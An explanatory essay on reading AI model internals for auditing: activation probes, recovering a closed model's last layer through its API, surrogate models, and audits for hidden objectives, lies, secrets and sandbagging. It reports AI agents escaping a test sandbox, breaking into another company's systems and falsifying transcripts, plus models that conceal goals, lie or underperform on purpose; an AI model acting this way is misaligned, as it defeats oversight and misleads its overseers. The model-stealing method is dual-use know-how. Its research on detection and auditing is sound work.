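Companies can read activations while a model is serving customers, without saving them. A linear probe on one layer of Llama takes about 16,000 operations per token, while the model itself takes 140 billion. Checking the same text with a separate one-billion-weight language model would take about 2 billion operations per token.

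*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, develops probes to detect misuse. Its results informed the probes that Google uses on Gemini. The paper cites earlier studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often sooner and with less compute than classifiers that read text.

A probe gives every token a score, and a single high score may mean very little. One solution that the paper mentions is an exponential moving average, which blends each new score with those before it. For example,

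new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × new score

If the average is 0.1, one score of 0.9 raises it only to 0.18, but 20 in a row raise it to 0.80. An alarm set at 0.5 would go off during the sustained run but not after the single high score.

Probes still aren't in wide use, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They can have trouble distinguishing an attack from legitimate security work, since both may involve searching the same program for the same flaw. They also have trouble pinpointing the harmful part of a long exchange. A probe needs very little computation, but scoring every token is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that serves the model, because copying activations out of that software is slow.

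To improve accuracy, the paper replaces the linear probe with a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one token to the next. Its training data consists of long records of AI agents at work, some from real use and some generated by an automated attacker. This seems sensible for cyber misuse, where a harmless-looking command may be part of an attack that began much earlier.

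OpenAI also describes classifiers for GPT-5.6 that check some outputs for cyber and biological misuse as the model produces them, and can pause a reply for several seconds while they review it. The description refers to outputs, which suggests that the classifiers read text and not activations. OpenAI does seem interested in interpretability, though. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

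Anthropic has used activations to examine models before release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbal descriptions of activations to find cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. An auditor who read only the transcript would have missed these cases, which matter because a model may behave better when it is being tested.

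On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. The team now focuses more on problems that affect safety within about 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

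Lindsey argues for reading activations mainly because written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are a good reason to monitor activations, but they don't show that monitoring works well enough to replace reading the text. Lindsey treats improving and evaluating these methods as unfinished work, to be done alongside deploying them.

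Investigators don't always have activations to examine. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Researchers from two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations. METR couldn't query the main model, which was a research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

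Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read its internals, but accepts that current tools are poorly suited to long episodes involving many agents. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That strengthens the case for looking at activations but makes them harder to recover afterwards. Even with the weights, replaying a falsified transcript would produce activations for the edited text. Investigators would need either an unaltered log of the tokens or activations saved at the time. A probe running during the incident would not have depended on the transcript, but someone would have had to train it beforehand to detect that kind of behaviour.

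## What can be learned about a closed model from its outputs?

Someone who can only query a closed model can still learn some facts about its internals. If the API returns log-probabilities, they can learn the width of the residual stream, most of the information in the last layer of weights, and how much each sentence of a prompt affected the answer. Outputs reveal much less about the earlier layers, so researchers often study an open-weight model instead and hope that the closed one works similarly.

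### Finding the width and the last layer

A language model's last step multiplies the final vector h by the unembedding matrix W_U to get a logit for every token:

logits = W_U h

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, the width of h. Llama 3.1 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but a width of 8,192, so its logits can't all vary independently.

The earlier toy example had a width of 2, with the row (2, 0) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "Rome". Suppose we add "Berlin" with the row (0, 2). If h is (5, 2), the three logits are 10, 7 and 4. If h is (1, 3), they are 2, 4 and 6. For every prompt, the logit for "Rome" is halfway between the other two. The logits for any other prompt are a linear combination of these two sets (12, 11 and 10, for example, is their sum). The three logits vary in only two independent directions, so an outsider who sees only logits can work out that h contains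 two numbers.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the same count on real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. If we collect the logits for more than d prompts, the number of independent directions stops rising at d, because the table of responses equals W_U times a table of final vectors. Such a product can't have more independent directions than d, the dimension shared by W_U and the final vectors. It has exactly d unless the final vectors or the columns of W_U span fewer than d dimensions.

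In practice, rounding errors add many faint extra directions. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the responses varied along each direction and looked for the sharpest drop. They tested this on six open-weight models, and their estimate was within one of the true width for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768 because, they found, the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

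No commercial API they knew of returned full logits. But OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which was enough to recover the rest. Suppose the logits are 10 for "Paris" and 4 for "Berlin", and a customer adds 8 to "Berlin". Its logit becomes 12, so its reported log-probability is 2 higher than that of "Paris". Subtracting the bias gives 2 − 8 = −6, the original difference. One request can do this for four tokens, with the most likely token as the reference. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes a similar method, developed independently, and estimates that one full set of logits takes about 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Finding the width, d, takes fewer requests because it requires the logits of only slightly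 more than d tokens for each prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
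| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

This attack is now mostly blocked. According to the accompanying blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API about 90 days later, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, both restricting requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models weren't vulnerable. The restriction makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, then work out the logit from the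 bias needed. Since then, OpenAI has also stopped returning log-probabilities for its strongest models.

### Below the last layer

The attack recovers W_U multiplied by an unknown d-by-d matrix, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Most models rescale the final vector to a fixed length, which restricts the logits to the surface of an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that fitting this ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown, which no number of further queries can determine.

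Someone with the recovered matrix can also calculate the final vector from any full set of logits, in the same unknown coordinates. In the toy example, logits of 10 for "Paris" and 4 for "Berlin" mean that h is (5, 2). Full logits therefore provide one set of real activations for each position in the text. Someone could still train a linear probe on these activations, because the probe's weights can adjust to the unknown coordinates. But the final vector is the sum of what every layer has added, and it can't be separated by layer without more information.

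The last layer is also a small part of the model. In Llama 3.1 70B it has about 1 billion of the 70 billion weights, or 1.5%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack to the layer below. Counting directions works because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication, whereas the layers before it also contain nonlinear operations.

Khilar used a toy model to test what an outsider can learn about the layer before the last one. The model's final vectors are 64 numbers wide and come from a feed-forward step with 32 units, whose inputs vary along only 8 directions. These vectors spanned 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface with only about 8, much as a circle is a one-dimensional line that takes two dimensions to draw. An outsider could tell from this mismatch that a nonlinear step comes just before the last layer, but could not recover all of that step's weights.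 Of the 2,048 weights in its first matrix, 1,792 could take any value without affecting any output, and Khilar could also add two units that cancelled each other out without changing the outputs.

Weights that never affect an output hardly need explaining, but the ambiguity also extends to parts of the network that do affect outputs, as with networks A and B, so it still matters for interpretation. Khilar leaves open whether the weights of a realistic transformer are equally hard to recover.

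The last layer may be more useful for identifying a model than for explaining it. In the toy example, a response in which "Rome" isn't halfway between "Paris" and "Berlin" must come from a different model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that customers use such patterns to check which model an API is serving and whether the company has updated it without saying so. If the answers change but the pattern in the logits doesn't, the company has probably changed something other than the last layer, such as the hidden instructions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes using the ellipsoid as a signature, since it is hard (though not cryptographically hard) for another model to imitate. Changing the model's weights can erase the signature, so it works better for recognizing an unmodified model than for tracing a stolen one.

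### Measuring which parts of a prompt matter

Log-probabilities for just two tokens are enough for a more direct kind of experiment. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a constant C, which depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary:

log P(Paris) = h · u_Paris − C

Here u_Paris is the row of W_U for "Paris". An outsider who sees only a few log-probabilities can't calculate C, but C is the same for every token, so it disappears when we subtract one log-probability from another:

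log P(Paris) − log P(Rome) = h · (u_Paris − u_Rome)

This difference is called the log-odds. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that it equals the projection of the final vector onto one direction, multiplied by that direction's length. With h = (5, 2), the two log-probabilities are about −0.05 and −3.05, which differ by 3. The direction is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1), and (5, 2) · (1, −1) is also 3. The outsider has therefore measured one property of an internal vector without seeing the vector or the weights.

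To find out how much a sentence mattered, a researcher deletes it, sends the shortened prompt and subtracts the new log-odds from the old. Suppose the full prompt contains two sentences of evidence:

| Prompt | Final vector (hidden from the outsider) | Log-odds of "Paris" over "Rome" | Effect of the deleted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | (5, 2) | 3 | |
| Without the first sentence | (3, 4) | −1 | 4 |
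| Without the second sentence | (8, 5) | 3 | 0 |

The first sentence had an effect of 4, and deleting it put "Rome" ahead of "Paris". This result is causal because the researcher changed only the prompt. A prompt with ten sentences takes eleven requests, one for the full version and one for each deletion.

Deleting the second sentence moved the final vector farther (4.2, compared with 2.8), but the change was at right angles to the direction that separates "Paris" from "Rome", so an outsider who measures only these two tokens would miss it.

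Deletion experiments also can't show which layers or attention heads used the deleted sentence, or whether the model looked up a fact or matched a keyword. Finding that out requires activation patching.

Deleting sentences from a prompt can mislead even about which sentences the answer depends on. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one may have no effect, although the answer depends on at least one of them. An answer may also depend on something missing from the text. If a passage lists a country's official languages and Dutch isn't among them, the answer "no" to whether Dutch is an official language depends on the whole list, so no single deletion will account for it. Removing a sentence can also leave an unnatural prompt that the model handles strangely.

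The method works best when the answer is one of a few fixed words. Free-form writing would require a different measure. APIs return only the most likely tokens, so if a model is confident in one answer, the alternative may be too improbable to be included. For the models that Chlenski and colleagues queried through APIs, up to 9.4% of the needed scores were missing on true-or-false questions, and between 13.5% and 51% were missing on a test with three possible answers.

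### Explaining a closed model with an open-weight one

A surrogate is an open-weight model that researchers study in place of a closed one. They can open it up completely, but their findings apply to the closed model only if the two work in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested how often that seems to be true. They compared eleven models: four each from the Llama and Qwen families, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran five of the models on their own hardware, with full access to the internals, and reached the other six through APIs. (Three of those six were large Llama models, which have open weights but were too big for the team to run.)

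Their main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each model, they recorded the log-odds of "true" over "false", then deleted each sentence in turn, including the question and the instructions, and recorded the change. They compared every pair of models using r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line prediction from the other's explains. It ranges from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for a perfect fit.

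Across 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for predictions but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. Predictions agreed better than effects in every pair. In the pairs most relevant here, with one model run locally and the other reached through an API, the median was 0.67 for predictions and 0.40 for effects. Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced the median for effects across all pairs to 0.17.

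Repeated runs of the same models agreed closely enough to allow an r² of at least 0.91 for every pair, so random variation doesn't explain why the observed r² was only 0.45. Some agreement arises without either model responding to a sentence's content. For example, deleting the question tends to make any model less confident in its answer. Shuffling the results among sentences with the same role, position and answers left an r² of 0.18, so the observed 0.45 reflects some agreement about content.

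The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 is less telling than it looks, though. If two models both give scores near +10 when the answer is "true" and near −10 when it is "false", their r² will be close to 1 even if the smaller differences among the "true" questions are unrelated. Much of the 0.72 therefore comes from the models getting the same questions right. Chlenski and colleagues checked this by splitting the prompts:

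| Prompts included | Median r² for predictions | Median r² for effects of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "true" and both models gave it | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is "false" and both models gave it | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Most of the gap disappears once the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses among questions that both models got right, so it would be wrong to conclude that models generally agree on answers more than on reasons. The safer conclusion is that a linear prediction from one model leaves more than half of the variation in another model's sentence effects unexplained. High agreement on predictions still helps in choosing a surrogate, because the pairs that ranked high on one measure nearly always ranked high on the other (a rank correlation of 0.94).

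A surrogate can do much better on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues examined Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage, which can be done without querying GPT-4o. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time. Guessing at random would have matched 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63%. On the other two-thirds of prompts, Qwen matched only 47% of the time. Ranking by Qwen's confidence instead didn't help.

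The surrogate is least useful for explaining mistakes, which are often what an auditor cares about most. When the target answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the two shared a top sentence only 40–49% of the time across the six models reached through APIs, even in the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, the figure was 66–80%. So Qwen can help explain a closed model's error only when it makes the same error.

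The team also tried rewriting the instructions instead of deleting sentences, on 400 prompts about whether one statement follows from another. Under the new instructions, the average r² was 0.48 for predictions but only 0.09 for the changes the rewriting caused. Even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, r² was only 0.10 for those changes, compared with 0.84 for predictions. A surrogate therefore seems to be a poor guide to how a closed model will respond to new instructions.

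### What the surrogate's internals predicted

Chlenski and colleagues could also compare internal signals in the five models they ran themselves. They measured how much each model attended to each sentence, averaged over all heads and layers. Attention patterns were very similar across models, with a median r² of 0.90. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose predictions agreed poorly with the other models', attended to much the same text. But one model's attention to a sentence predicted almost nothing about how deleting that sentence would affect another model (r² = 0.002).

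Attention patterns require access to a model's internals and look reassuringly similar across models, but they reveal little about what drives the answer. Deletion effects agree less well across models, but an outsider can measure them through an API, and they capture a causal effect directly. This pattern has been called the access–validity inversion.

The r² of 0.002 somewhat exaggerates how poorly attention predicts the effect of deleting a sentence. An attention score can't be negative, but a deletion can push the answer towards either "true" or "false", so the scores couldn't predict the direction. When the team looked only at the size of the effect, the r² rose to 0.20. Some of that came from the question itself, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect. Among passage sentences alone, the r² was 0.14.

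Chlenski and colleagues got better results with another internal signal, the distance the final vector moved when they deleted a sentence. Among passage sentences, this distance in one model predicted the size of the effect in another with an r² of 0.43, but the direction of the movement was much less consistent between models. This resembles the second sentence in the "Paris" example, where the vector moved a long way without changing the answer. They suggest that training makes models similar along the few directions that determine their outputs and leaves them freer to differ along the rest.

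The comparison also favours deletion by design, because the study tried to predict the effect of deleting part of the prompt, which a deletion experiment on the closed model measures directly. Activation patching and sparse autoencoders are used to study how the network produces that effect, and Chlenski and colleagues tested neither. Their results cover classification tasks with a few fixed answers. Attention is also only one internal signal, and researchers already disputed its value as an explanation. The inversion is therefore a good reason not to treat similar attention patterns as proof of a shared mechanism, but it is a weak argument against studying internals in general.

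### How close open-weight models are to closed ones

Researchers can use an open-weight model as a surrogate for a closed one only on tasks the open-weight model can do. If it can't find a certain kind of software flaw, studying it won't reveal how the closed model finds one.

In late 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models at those levels sooner, so the true gap could be larger.

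How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its general index for models released from January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, found a longer lag on cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. This difference may arise because public questions, or close copies of them, end up in training data and make open-weight models look more capable than they are.

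A three-month lag on benchmarks doesn't establish that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good stand-in for Claude Fable 5.1, because a benchmark score only counts correct answers. Two models can both score 80% while failing on different questions, and even two that agree on every answer may reach their answers in different ways. Chlenski and colleagues' results suggest that a close relationship between models guarantees little similarity. Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 2.5-14B, which belong to the same family, had an r² of 0.80 for predictions but only 0.56 for the effects of deleting sentences. Across all pairs, models from the same family agreed on those effects only slightly better than models from different families (0.49 compared with 0.44). Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B were the most similar pair, with an r² of 0.96 for predictions and 0.83 for the effects of deleting sentences.

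It is sensible to test a surrogate against its target on the behaviour in question before relying on it. This has become harder for the newest closed models. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither returns log-probabilities. A researcher could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 900 of 1,000 replies are "true", the log-odds are about log(900/100), or 2.2. But GPT-4.1's log-odds on some BoolQ questions were above 30, and at 30 a researcher would need about ten trillion replies to see a single "false". Counting would therefore detect only the sentences whose removal leaves both answers likely enough to appear in the sample.

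Reasoning models complicate this further because they write out their reasoning before they answer, so the final vector depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. Deleting a sentence from the prompt can change the reasoning, but so can random sampling. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to average over many replies to each version of the prompt, even if the API returned log-probabilities.

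## Does deeper access lead to better findings?

In 2024, AI companies usually let outside auditors only send prompts and read the replies. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little access for a rigorous audit. Auditors can show that a model is capable of a bad reply by finding one, but they can't rule out bad replies they haven't seen, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. They also have to guess which prompts matter. A developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

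Their main example is an auditor who wants to show that a model isn't sycophantic, in the sense that it doesn't adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who sees only outputs can do no more than collect examples of good behaviour. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. That would be good evidence, but it seems likely to be rare, because a competent model's activations reflect what the user has just written. The classifier will usually succeed, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

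The case for gradients and fine-tuning is simpler. An auditor with gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a harmful reply, instead of searching by trial and error. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to develop prompts on an open-weight model, then trying them on the closed models. Fine-tuning can restore harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

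Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and did not compare audits of one model at different levels of access. They accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that methods for reading internals are imperfect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it lets auditors easily repeat queries, use the same methods on any system and observe what that system would do in practice. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an informative audit without being enough. How much the extra access improves an audit is an empirical question.

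### A hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic gave research teams a model that it had trained to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, and the team that failed had only API access.

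This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but the successful teams had both the training data and more than API access to the model. Separating the two effects would have required a team with the training data but only API access. A planted objective enters the model through training, so someone who searches the data may find it more or less written down. That would be a finding about the data, and the same search might not reveal an objective that nobody planted.

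Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post from July 2025, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning, so the data seems to deserve a good part of the credit, though the post doesn't put a number on it. (The researchers also developed the agent on the same game they tested it on, so its success rate may be flattering.)

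### What the weights leave out

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* concludes that closed models aren't sufficient for research into a model's mechanisms and that open weights are only sometimes sufficient. Weights contain the result of training but not its history, so to find out why a model learned something, researchers often need the training data, gradients or checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

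A researcher with only the final weights may be able to show that an attention head copies earlier words. Checkpoints also let them find out when the head began to copy and whether the model gained other abilities at the same time. Several training runs from different random starting points help establish whether such a head is typical or an accident of one run. The training data matters even for simple tests, because a model that does well on an exam may have seen the questions in training. A few developers, including those of Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, release all of this.

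Liu and Yang's networks, which predict deaths in simulated patient records, show what can go wrong without this history. In some of the records, high values of one laboratory test raised the risk of death. Networks trained on them also learned that this test interacted with other tests, which was false. Three networks trained on different samples of the same patients learned the same false interaction, with strengths of −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85. Even a perfect reading of the weights would therefore give a false account of the patients. Liu and Yang could spot the error because they had written the formula that generated the records.

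Casper and colleagues make a similar case for documentation, which they call "outside-the-box" access. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can test other things. The developer's fine-tuning code and settings can also save weeks of work, since fine-tuning a model well takes a lot of experimentation.

Even for studying behaviour, weights have one clear advantage over queries because they stay the same. A company can change a closed model without notice. For example, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 tests now, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model. Hidden instructions or filters may also be responsible for what an outsider observes in a closed model.

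### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues measured how far one resource can make up for another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many weights the probe itself contained. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Higher levels added logits or log-probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output.

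The first audit estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Suppose a classifier approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, so the gap is 0.10. If an auditor tests 50 people from each group and counts the approvals, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.10

which is as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 people from each group, it falls to 0.01. Hidden layers can't add much here because the gap is a property of the outputs. The results on small classifiers with five inputs each agree with this. For all but the smaller probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

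In the second audit, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a similar input, chosen because it gets the opposite answer. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answer had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the logit added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing.

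Network A, the toy network that computes an absolute difference, shows why access to the first layer helps. Suppose an auditor asks for the network's response to (2, 1) and the developer returns its response to (1, 3) instead. The output is 2, which looks plausible to someone who doesn't know what A computes. But the hidden units are 0 and 2, and A's first unit is active whenever x1 is larger than x2, so it can't be 0 for (2, 1).

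An auditor with the weights could run the query and compare answers, provided the weights belonged to the model in use. Goyal and colleagues' scale of access stops at activations, so their study doesn't measure what weights would add to any of the three audits.

The third audit looks for lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and an instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe sees the question and the reply but not the instruction. Its average AUROC was:

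| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, but the best results needed both the extra data and the layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The benefit of access also depended on the model. Going from the reply text alone to full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, where the text alone already gave 0.91. These results suggest that a company that refuses to share internals could give the auditor more queries instead. This would work well for fairness and fairly well for these lies. It would not work for swapped answers if the auditor saw only yes or no.

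The comparison probably underrates black-box auditing slightly. The probe received the text as compressed token counts, a crude representation. A capable language model given the same text could judge whether the statement was true.

"Compute" also has a narrow meaning in this study, the size of the probe. The probes in the lie tests had between about 1,200 and 30,000 weights. Running the largest takes roughly 60,000 operations, a tiny fraction of what a language model needs for a single token. With 3,000 transcripts, a larger probe added at most 0.035. An auditor would still need the computing power to run the model, as Goyal and colleagues had to do with all four language models to get the activations.

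### New kinds of lie

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the model deliberately chose a wrong answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. Llama's probe scored 0.49 on these lies, no better than guessing.

More access sometimes made lie detection worse. Probes detected deliberately wrong answers best with log-probabilities, and did slightly worse when they were also given hidden layers. For probes with hidden layers, more training transcripts lowered scores on new lies by about 0.02 on average. A likely reason is that the model had been told to deceive, and its activations still contained traces of that instruction. A probe could score well by detecting the instruction, but this would be useless when the model lied without being told to.

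Lies that come from training are a harder test, and probably a more realistic one. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to use certain knowledge while denying that they had it. One model treats the user as a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form "allée", but when asked, it answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

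Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of activation probe, a classifier based on log-probabilities, and a language model that judged the written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies, where chance is 0.5. When prompts told the models to lie, the probes and the log-probability classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, these scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The language model that judged the reasoning scored 0.82.

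That judge had an advantage, because the researchers had confirmed each model's secret belief by finding it in the written reasoning. A model that kept the belief out of its reasoning would be much harder for such a judge to catch. Still, the result suggests that an auditor may gain more from the full reasoning, which is ordinary text, than from activations. API customers usually get only a summary of that reasoning.

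Cooney and colleagues also reran an earlier study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. They found a discrepancy in how the study's released code set the alarm threshold, and correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. Goyal and colleagues report that another comparison, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, found that white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

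### Getting a model to reveal a secret

In one black-box technique, an auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a related technique, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, because training to keep a secret may apply only when the model speaks as the assistant.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box techniques with two white-box methods, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret and asked a smaller model to guess each one from the evidence. On two of the three, the black-box techniques led to the right answer more than 90% of the time. The white-box methods also helped, but less. A model asked directly can refuse without recalling its secret, and then the activations contain no trace of it. In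 the third test, where the model gave hints about a secret word, every method did badly on direct questions.

White-box methods had looked much better in an earlier draft of the paper. The team had trained the secret-word models on a small, narrow set of examples, which biased their activations towards the secret on all sorts of text. Adding ten times as many unrelated conversations removed most of that bias. White-box tools may therefore work better on planted secrets than on secrets a model picks up in ordinary training.

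In a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. The next two, automated versions of the tricks described above, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

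The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for versions that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points for versions that had received the stronger kind. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, did harm overall because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating those faults.

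The agent often had the evidence it needed but failed to use it. One hidden behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. A sparse autoencoder picked out directions for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. In another case, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the black-box tools, it found the bias in 15. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025, and a more capable one might learn more from the same internals.

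These results don't quite mean that API access is enough, because many APIs don't let users write part of the model's reply or have it continue raw text. Anyone with the weights can do both. The text-completion tool was also most successful, at 86.6%, on models that had been trained on documents. It probably worked by getting the model to produce text similar to those documents, which gave the agent an indirect look at the training data.

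### Hidden abilities

A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform on tests and another tried to identify them among honest models. Methods based on outputs failed because the models could convincingly imitate weaker ones. Linear probes were more promising but also flagged honest models with unusual habits.

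The most useful form of access was permission to train the models. A small amount of training on the test task brought back the hidden ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to settle whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for that purpose, but caution that models trained to underperform on cue may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being trained to.

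### When the weights added nothing

Liu and Yang's study is the clearest case in which deeper access made no difference. Given a calculator, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, whether or not it could see the weights. It also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

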